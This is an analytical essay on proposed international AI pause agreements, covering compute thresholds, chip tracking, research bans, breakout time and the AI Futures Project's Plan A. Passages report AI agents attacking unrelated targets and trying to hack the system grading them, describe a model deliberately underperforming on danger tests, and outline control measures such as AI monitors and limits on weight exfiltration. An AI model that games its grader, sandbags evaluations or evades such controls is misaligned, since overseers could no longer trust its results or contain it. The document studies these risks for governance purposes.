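| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under a year | New training methods need less bandwidth |
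| Licences in a chip's built-in software | Under a year | A well-funded owner could tamper with them |
| Tamper-proof processors that supervise each chip | About two years to several | Needs new or modified chips |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that existing verification methods are enough. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, where they could read messages, code and computing logs, and question the staff. They would learn many trade secrets, but the essay replies that both governments can already steal these fairly easily. That may not resolve the concern, since governments seldom hand over secrets just because a rival might steal them. Still, Scher and Thiergart also think physical access can often make up for missing technology. The main obstacle is that governments are unwilling to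 grant this access.

### From who obeys to who gets caught

With China bound by the treaty, the race objection becomes a question of how many chips a government could hide.

A government that hid 100,000 H100s could use them to do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, which is roughly the scale of the largest runs in 2025. But the chips would draw around 100 megawatts in total. To keep each site too small for satellites to detect reliably, the government would have to spread the chips over more than ten sites and train across all of them. If the tracking of new chips worked, it would also struggle to get more. This is a much smaller danger than an open race with dozens of Chinese companies, though a government that cheated successfully would still be ahead of everyone who obeyed.

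Relocating also gets harder, because a company that moved to another member country would face the same ceiling, and exporters would refuse to send chips to a country outside the treaty. The remaining route is smuggling, which can happen on a large scale. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged the co-founder of a technology company with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at the 2025 price that MIRI's researchers used.

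With production quotas, the treaty can also shrink the part of the overhang that comes from unused chips. A registry without quotas would only let governments measure the overhang. Licences would also help at the end of the pause, because regulators could raise each chip's budget in steps. But researchers would keep improving their methods throughout the pause, so the software overhang would remain.

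But the power objection gets stronger, because whoever issues the licences could shut down most of the world's AI chips by refusing renewals.

### How better methods wear the limit away

The treaty's biggest problem is that developers who can't use more compute can look for methods that need less of it (the substitution objection). If a capability requires C FLOP today and better methods cut that requirement by a factor of r every year, it will require C / r^t FLOP after t years.

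Take a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today. At the speed assumed earlier, training it in a month would take about 1,000 H100s. Once it needs less than 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth as much, ten would do. The time until then depends heavily on r:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach a hundredth |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 20 times | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

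Ten H100s cost around $310,000 in 2025, which a small company could afford. They use about as much electricity as three or four kettles, and no satellite would find them.

To keep a dangerous capability out of reach, the treaty body would have to lower the ceiling as fast as methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise this and suggest a panel of experts with the power to revise the ceiling quickly. The panel would test new models and lower the ceiling when one matched an older model's performance with less compute. But it would learn about a better method only after someone had used it, and it might never learn about a secret one. Each cut would also outlaw some training that had been legal and bring smaller clusters under inspection.

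Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the ceiling dropped, the search for hidden chips would fail first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and employ few people who might reveal them. They expect the tracking of new chips to remain much more reliable, since inspectors follow each chip individually, no matter how few chips it takes to break the rules. Chips already hidden when the treaty began would therefore become more dangerous every year, which is a strong reason to count chips early.

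They are also fairly optimistic about monitoring known chips, but to rule out a secret run of 10^22 FLOP, the site with 100,000 H100s would have to account for all but about eight chip-hours in every million. If inspectors can't get enough certainty, Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to switch the facility off. That works at any ceiling, but it also stops the inference the treaty was supposed to allow.

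### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

The estimate of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only improvements in pre-training. The estimate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training.

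Scher measured how fast the compute needed to reach various scores on an index of ten benchmarks had fallen. For each score, he used the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The yearly reduction ranged from a factor of about 2 at one score to almost 30,000 at another, with a weighted average of about 60 and a median of 16.

A commenter suspected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, had inflated the average. Scher removed two of them and got an average of 44, while the median stayed at 16. His overall guess is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200, so he doesn't treat 60 as the most likely rate.

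Improvements are sometimes fast, though. A Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba used roughly a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen2.5 model released about seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. If that pace lasted a year, the compute needed to reach the same performance would fall about 40-fold.

Scher's figure of 60 measures how quickly developers catch up with existing capabilities. They can distil a stronger model or use it to write training data, and the usual estimates leave out the compute that went into the stronger model. A treaty is mostly meant to prevent models that nobody has built yet, which developers can't distil, so 60 is probably too high for that purpose. It is more relevant to existing capabilities, which small developers could reproduce with less and less compute under the treaty.

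Some of the measured progress also depends on scale. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 6-fold compared with an older design in a very small training run, and 26-fold in one 30 times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that methods improved efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but known innovations account for less than a 100-fold gain in small runs. A treaty that stopped runs from growing would presumably slow this kind of progress, and small secret clusters would benefit less from it.

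Better data matters too. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay and the 2024 paper, thinks it may explain more of the gains than better algorithms do. His best guess is that, overall, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. At his best guess, the model in the example would need a hundredth of the compute after about two years. Across the 80% range, that reduction would take between 1.2 and 6.6 years.

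Past rates might not continue under a treaty. Researchers would have less compute for experiments than they would without it, which should slow them down. But the treaty doesn't restrict inference, so they could use AI systems to find better methods. Two years is a reasonable middle guess for how long a hundredfold fall would take, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Other ways to lose the ability to restrain AI

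A government that doesn't want a pause now might want one later, when it may be too late. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI explains how this could happen. He assumes a treaty that also restricts research, but most of the dangers he describes would be at least as serious for a treaty that left research free.

One difficulty in enforcing such a treaty is the spread of hardware. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. States might stockpile chips before a treaty starts, or refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips, which is difficult if they can't look everywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear sites, which provides some precedent for intrusive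 checks between rivals.

Another danger is distributed training, in which many small clusters work together over the internet. Each cluster could be small enough to escape monitoring, even though together they carried out a forbidden training run. Governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it. They could also monitor smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more people. Barnett thinks that if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become infeasible.

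Releasing a dangerous model would be worse still. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Once thousands of people had downloaded such a model, a ceiling on training would not stop them from using it. Even if the developer never released it, other governments couldn't be sure that every copy had been deleted, because nobody knows how to verify that.

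Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each kind of damage. They could overcome the influence of AI companies or another state's refusal to accept inspectors. Collecting scattered chips would be difficult. Undoing algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible.

Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett wants governments to prepare before they decide whether to pause. They could track chips now, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent compute from large data centres instead of owning chips. These steps would cost far less than a pause and make the Pause Button easier to enforce. They wouldn't stop AI methods from improving, and he thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

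## A verified global halt that also restricts chips and research

A treaty that limits only computing power weakens as researchers find ways to train the same models with fewer chips. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore restrict research as well. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 as an example of what governments could sign if they became seriously worried about superintelligence, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated the case for it the following May. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

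The draft grew out of an idea in MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Governments would first build an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development) and use it later. Someone who opposes a halt today could still support building the switch.

### What the draft would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

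The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

- The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve the run in writing.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.
- Developers may give a model that existed before the agreement at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

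The ban applies to training runs above about a five-hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. That limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by then, and people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

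Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Chips in different buildings would count as one group if they had fast connections or worked on the same job. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

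Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its disputed status would make it awkward to include in a global halt. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but still admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement might work for chip factories.

Governments would have 120 days to move all the larger groups of chips into monitored sites. That deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's timetable, which has inspectors monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day but allows two years to find the smallest clusters.

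### How far sixteen chips could get

The limit of 16 chips is supposed to make a banned training run impractically slow for anyone outside the monitored sites. The time a run takes is:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Scher and colleagues assume the chips use an 8-bit number format, which is less precise but faster, and run at half their peak rate. Under these assumptions, an H100 does about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, and 16 of them do 1.6 × 10^16. The last column of the table uses 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a more typical speed.

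| Limit | Fast estimate | Slower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, the cap on further training of older models | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins | 2 years | 5 years |

A small group could secretly exceed the monitoring threshold within weeks, but it would need years to complete a training run large enough to be banned. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with 10^22 FLOP had seemed harmless up to 2025.

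Bigger hidden clusters are a more serious problem. On the fast estimate, 100 H100s would complete a banned run in about four months, and 1,000 would take 12 days. Inspectors should find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they would find clusters of 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

All these times assume that methods stay the same. If methods improved a hundredfold, 16 chips could match the results of today's 10^24 FLOP run in about a week. At Anson Ho's best guess for the rate of progress, methods would improve that much in only two years.

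### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea", but they don't see how a halt could last without them, because inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters as methods improved.

Progress can also come in leaps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the older estimate of threefold a year. A similar leap could come with little warning during a halt. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, and then the limits on hardware would hardly matter.

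The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models and on ways to spread training across many sites. It also restricts work on better AI chips, because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. The technical body would ban some of this research and let the rest continue under supervision. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish the banned research.

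Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, materials and robots for particular tasks, would stay legal. People would dispute where the boundary lies, since a better way to train a medical model might also work for a general one. The technical body would have to decide such cases and could move the boundary as the field changed.

American law offers some precedent for restricting research. It treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. It isn't clear that this is constitutional. The question came up in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

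### Whether inspectors could check a research ban

Research is harder to check than data centres because a new training method can be a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin School, predicts that rules on AI in data centres will become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that governments could try. Scher calls five of them useful supports rather than verification in the usual sense.

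| Target | Candidate mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; leaders insisting on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; records open to inspectors; tests for unexplained gains in models; secure workplaces |
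| Use of declared chips (5) | Checking training runs for new methods; checking what running models are working on; checking training data; looking for banned experiments; allowing only approved models to run |
| Non-proliferation (3) | Preventing AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping existing methods and data secret |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way of finding covert projects. The US financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, offers a model. For organisations that inspectors already know about, he prefers automated checks of code and of AI models' work, with people reviewing only suspicious cases. That would expose fewer trade secrets, but someone would have to make sure the checking software ran every time and nobody could fool it.

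Other proposed measures look weak. Signed statements would do little against a competent cheat, and scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening people. Restricting chips to approved models resembles the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record of preventing copying.

Scher cites discouraging evidence on how much hardware researchers need. Peter Barnett studied the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had come up with about half of these innovations using less computing power than 8 H100s. Eight H100s is half of what the draft lets anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

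An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, though. People in the industry say this happens often, and some of the most important innovations, including the transformer, help far more in large training runs than in small ones. A secret team could come up with many promising methods but struggle to learn which ones work at scale. If it tested them on a monitored cluster, inspectors could notice that the code used an unapproved method.

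The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier development. A broader count of relevant researchers would include tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they worked.

Most would probably obey the law anyway. Scher guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress is proportional to effort, and methods would otherwise improve tenfold a year, then with 10% of the effort a hundredfold improvement would take 20 years instead of two.

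Research probably isn't that predictable. The remaining researchers might choose better projects and duplicate less of each other's work, so a tenth of the effort might still produce a third of the progress. A hundredfold improvement would then take six years, which is three times as long as without a ban but far less than the decades a halt might need.

### Countries that refuse to join

An agreement between the United States and China would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years unless the coalition enforces the halt everywhere.

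They think most governments would join, partly because members could keep their AI chips and buy more. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement. If those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could add sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. That member would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

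Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack of this kind, but a country outside the coalition would not be bound by that promise. If its leaders thought superintelligence was harmless or many years away, they would see the attack as an ordinary act of war. The threat of attack is also much less believable if that country has nuclear weapons.

Governments have used force against nuclear programs before. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, and both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues believe it might not survive a single country building superintelligence, so their agreement would have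 to work better than the treaty it copies.

### What becomes of the four objections

The overhang objection would no longer apply if the coalition used all the powers in the draft. Researchers would no longer be improving methods openly, and the Executive Council could limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. But that limit is optional, and without it companies could keep buying chips to serve customers, then switch them all to training if the agreement suddenly collapsed.

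An orderly end would be less dangerous, and the draft has no expiry date for companies to prepare for. By contrast, START, the 1991 nuclear treaty that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers perhaps the closest precedent, had a 15-year limit. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include several years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Superintelligence, if it is developed at all, might then be built in a single, globally monitored project.

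The substitution objection still partly applies. Companies couldn't replace large training runs with better algorithms or chips, but they could still get more out of the models they already had. The draft's definition of training methods leaves out prompting, for example, because prompting doesn't change the model. Companies could also connect old models to new tools, or give them more time to reason. The technical body would test for unexpected gains, and its director could tighten the limits on training, chips and research for up to 30 days without waiting for the council's approval.

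The objection that companies would relocate is still mostly an objection about cheating, as it was under the Pause Button, because a company that left the coalition would have to smuggle its chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Researchers are easier to move than chips, and a few hundred of them could make a large difference to a country outside the agreement. The draft proposes paying them to stay as part of its solution. An international centre founded in 1994 similarly gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

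Between members, the race objection also becomes a question of whether others would cheat. But the United States would still have reason to object, because it would have to stop while it was ahead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal, along with harm to industry and financial markets and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. They think racing is worse. An American government that expected to win the race and control what it built would disagree.

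### Secret state projects

A government that hid 1,000 H100s could do a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but would need more than three years for one of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs in 2025. It could go faster with more chips, but satellites or suppliers' records would be more likely to expose it. It might instead split the work between many small sites, but according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, such a network is highly unlikely to stay secret.

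A serious weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. A member can request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council has to approve the request by consensus, and those two countries are its only initial members. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a similar inspection, although no country has ever requested one.

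Blocking an inspection wouldn't necessarily protect the suspect, because the draft lets any member take forceful action on credible evidence without the council's permission. But the accuser would have to choose between living with its suspicions and attacking a nuclear power. An amendment barring council members from voting on inspections of their own sites would be an obvious improvement, if both governments would sign it.

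The draft allows less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and relies more on automated checks. This is probably necessary to get armed forces to agree, but it also gives a government an obvious place to put a secret project.

Whistleblowers might expose what inspectors couldn't see, and the draft promises them and their families asylum, but they would take enormous risks in an authoritarian country. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines a comparable treaty proposed by the campaign group ControlAI and argues that it would probably struggle in China because it is based on a misunderstanding of how a one-party state works.

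### Breakout time

A government might also break the agreement openly. The time it would then need to build the forbidden system, called breakout time, limits how long other countries have to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of at least a year, meaning Iran would need that long to get enough material for a bomb.

The draft lets countries keep their data centres, so breakout could be quick. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days to a month. Building superintelligence would presumably take much longer, but nobody knows how much longer, and the research agenda that preceded the draft lists this as an open question.

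If countries destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories, breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rejected this because it would also end the use of existing AI models. They think good monitoring and a willingness to act would give the coalition enough time. To leave under the agreement's rules, a country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters, but one that planned to race for superintelligence would be very unlikely to announce its exit a year ahead. The coalition could make a sudden exit harder by giving the United States and China switches that permanently disable each other's chips, or by putting important data centres in third countries.

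An agreement can also become less stable over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop developing more capable AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A secret project can therefore make the same progress in less time each year. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After two years, it would need less than six months.

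The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, while doubling it gives the countries no reason to sign at all. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so these figures are not forecasts.

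MIRI's draft could stop much of the growth in computing power by capping chip production and banning work on better chips. The United States and China would both have to agree to the cap before either had built up a large stock of chips.

### AI systems that do the research

Many checks on research rely on humans doing the work. A secret project has to recruit from the few researchers who are good enough, and any of them might reveal the project. If an AI model can do their work, a government needs only a copy of the model and enough chips to run it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, and thinks they become more dangerous once AI can do research without human experts.

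Inspectors could monitor AI systems for signs that they were designing experiments or writing code for banned research. This would help at declared sites, and people might object to it less than to inspectors reading researchers' messages. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to cover nearly every cluster to be confident that no model was doing such work. Small models could even run on consumer hardware.

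The 2025 draft avoided most of this problem by assuming that governments would act in time. Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much, so inspectors could focus on training. If a model that could automate much of AI development already existed, governments would also have to control how people used it.

That assumption looks much weaker at the end of 2026, because AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research and the AI Futures Project forecasts full automation in 2027. An agreement signed now would need strict rules on running the best existing models and might have to require withdrawing some of them, though any whose weights were already public could not be recalled.

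### Thresholds from 2025

The draft's numbers are out of date too. Scher and colleagues based them on the methods of mid-2025, about 16 months ago. If the compute needed for a given result has fallen threefold a year since then, a training run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves what would have taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, the equivalent is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

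To ban the same capabilities as before, the coalition would have to lower the main threshold to between 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the limit on unmonitored chips fell in proportion, it would drop from 16 H100s to four, or to less than one. Finding every group of 16 is already the hardest part of the search, and the tighter limit would also cover many more small businesses and some hobbyists.

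The 10^23 FLOP allowance for further training of existing models may be a bigger gap. It now applies to much stronger models than it did in 2025, and post-training accounts for much recent progress. If a coalition kept the old allowance, companies could use it to turn permitted models into ones the coalition had meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues expected to revise their numbers, and the technical body could change them after the agreement began. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign, so they suggest working up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with joint statements, research on verification and shared information about chips. When a journal published the proposal in July 2026, they still described it as technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that further advances could make it less effective. A staged approach is easier to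 start, but each year it takes makes the inspectors' work harder, because they would have to find smaller clusters and control more capable models.

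## A negotiated slowdown that keeps frontier research going

MIRI's halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China make a similar deal, but then keep building more capable AI under joint supervision. Safety researchers would keep getting better models to study, which they would not get under a full halt.

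### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a recommendation, not a forecast. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues wrote it as a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and they call the proposal Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it pays. The plan has roughly four stages:

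1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find out where the existing ones are. They move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s, existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train better models in these data centres, up to a ceiling on capabilities. The two governments raise the ceiling together.
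3. In the mid-2030s, developers pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They run millions or billions of copies of these AIs, many of which work on alignment.
4. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes after this handover.

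Other countries follow the rules in exchange for access to the models and a share of the wealth, but have little say in the decisions.

The two governments would also let each other see all AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way they would decide what to regulate. Each could object to work by the other's companies before it became dangerous.

Plan A and MIRI's draft both begin with inspectors counting chips. MIRI's draft would then ban large training runs and restrict research on better methods, while Plan A would let both continue at a controlled pace. Plan A would hardly feel like a pause to most people. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

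### Why the plan doesn't stop AI completely

Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the agreement would collapse. The last of the START nuclear treaties expired in 2026, and he expects that an AI treaty that did nothing for fifty years would fail too, restarting the race. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the planners' view that it is better to build superintelligence sooner under good conditions than later in a chaotic race.

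Hidden chips are another reason to hurry. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

That estimate of a decade depends on how much a secret project could do with few chips. Tadepalli assumed, for Anthropic, that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the same holds for a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips and all of its researchers, the project would move at about 15% of full speed and take about six and a half years to make a year's worth of progress. If it also had only a tenth of the researchers, the same progress would take more than 23 years. On this assumption the planners' estimate is plausible, but the true figure could be several years shorter. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the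 planners had different intuitions about secret projects and that they are still very unsure.

Better chips and methods would also make the deal, like any limit on computing power, harder to enforce. MIRI would restrict research to prevent this. Alexander thinks stopping such progress entirely could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown.

These are good reasons not to wait fifty years, but weaker reasons not to wait five or ten. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, though they want the option of a much longer one. The planners are somewhat sympathetic to this view, and write that the choice between Plan A and a longer shutdown, which they call Plan S, might depend mainly on how optimistic one is about the future of a deal between America and China.

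Plan A also creates an overhang, because it holds back software while the supply of chips keeps growing. If people lost control, AI could then improve much faster than it would today. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then building huge structures out of tinder to study it, though Forethought admits the analogy is flawed. A critic in an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* makes a similar complaint about Plan S, which would let chip factories expand slowly. He would rather shrink the world's stock of chips and ban research into better ones, so that any later race would start slowly.

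### A pause that waits for a danger sign

Plan A resembles an older idea, the conditional pause. In the 2023 online debate about pausing, one contributor argued against a blanket ban on models more powerful than GPT-4. He preferred a rule under which a company stops when its model fails a standard test for danger and resumes when it has enough evidence that the danger won't arise.

His example was a test of whether an AI could copy itself and keep running without human help. The company would have to stop if the model could do, say, 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability.

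A pause that starts later gives safety researchers more powerful models to study. It may also last longer, because governments and the public should be more willing to stop once they have seen clear evidence of danger. More people can support it, since no one has to give up something they are already doing.

The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training after their models attacked real systems, and calls for a slowdown grew much louder. But the companies themselves chose when to stop and when to start again. A company can also easily change a condition it has set for itself. Anthropic, for example, replaced its original promise to pause with one that applies only while it has a lead.

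Scher and colleagues at MIRI object that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will develop dangerous abilities, so a pause that waits for signs of danger could start too late.

A company might also teach its model to do badly on the test. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably catch this, for instance by training the model on the tested tasks to see whether its score jumps. Such checks wouldn't help if the test measured the wrong thing.

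Plan A combines a planned pause with a conditional one. Developers stop at a capability level the planners chose in advance, and go further only when people are confident about alignment. The level is meant to be low enough that mistakes are survivable, but the planners have to judge this before anyone has built such AIs.

### Whether safety research needs new models

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would stall safety research. Engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. She said alignment depends on the same kind of feedback. A pause at GPT-4's level would leave researchers testing their ideas on models that, in her view, developers could already align pretty well.

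Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued on internet forums and ran occasional toy experiments. She thought this work had achieved very little at best and had left the field with several misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

She also doubted that a government could stop capabilities research without stopping alignment research. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both better behaved and more useful. If officials had to approve each safety project because it might make AI more capable, she expected safety research to slow down a great deal.

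The years before 2020 are a poor guide to a pause that starts now, because researchers would keep the existing capable models, which they did not have then. The objection therefore depends on how much researchers can still learn from those models.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

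The attack on Hugging Face is an example of what has changed. OpenAI's agents, which Amodei describes as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody could have studied this behaviour in GPT-4. Researchers can now try to reproduce it, find out what in the training caused it, and test whether a fix works, all without a more capable model.

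Amodei, who runs a company that sells new models, wants to slow training rather than halt it. But his argument also supports a complete halt, because if today's models are as rich a source of insight as he thinks, safety researchers could keep learning from them for some time during one.

Today's models may not reveal the problems that matter most. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only in very capable AI, when people might be unable to recover from a failure. If they are right, Belrose is also right that researchers can't fully study those problems in weaker models. But building stronger models to study them could be fatal. Whether someone wants to keep building therefore depends on whether they expect early failures to be small and fixable or expect the first serious one to be beyond recovery.

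The objection is strongest against a total halt. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could keep running existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, even allowing some training runs above the usual limit. But safety researchers often need to change how a model learns, and the draft restricts new training methods, so some would have to ask permission, much as Belrose feared. Researchers would also have less left to learn from the existing models after ten years than after one.

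A treaty that limits only large training runs does less harm because researchers could still invent new methods and test them on small models, although they would have to guess whether the results applied to bigger ones.

Plan A largely avoids the objection. Developers would keep producing stronger models until the mid-2030s, and researchers would then have years to work with AIs of roughly human ability. In the *AI 2040* discussion, one of the plan's authors hopes that many people with access to such AIs for many years would make progress on the remaining problems.

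Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, thinks that it settles too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the exact opposite. The response seems more convincing, since the plan raises capabilities in steps and lets people watch what happens after each one. However, developers could experiment only as fast as two governments allowed.

### What the extra time would be for

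The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to spend six months writing safety protocols. Amodei wants time for companies to align and protect their models, for outsiders to check the results, and for the public to debate how to use AI. The AI Futures Project wants AI systems to do most of the alignment research themselves.

One reason to slow down late is that, according to Lifland and colleagues, an extra month is worth much more when AIs are highly capable, because those AIs can help with alignment and governance. The risk of going too fast is also greater then.

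Researchers would first have to get useful work out of AIs they couldn't fully trust. The plan relies on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious damage even if it tries to. Developers would keep the AIs in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers would also build a few deliberately misaligned AIs under tight security to see what they tried to do.

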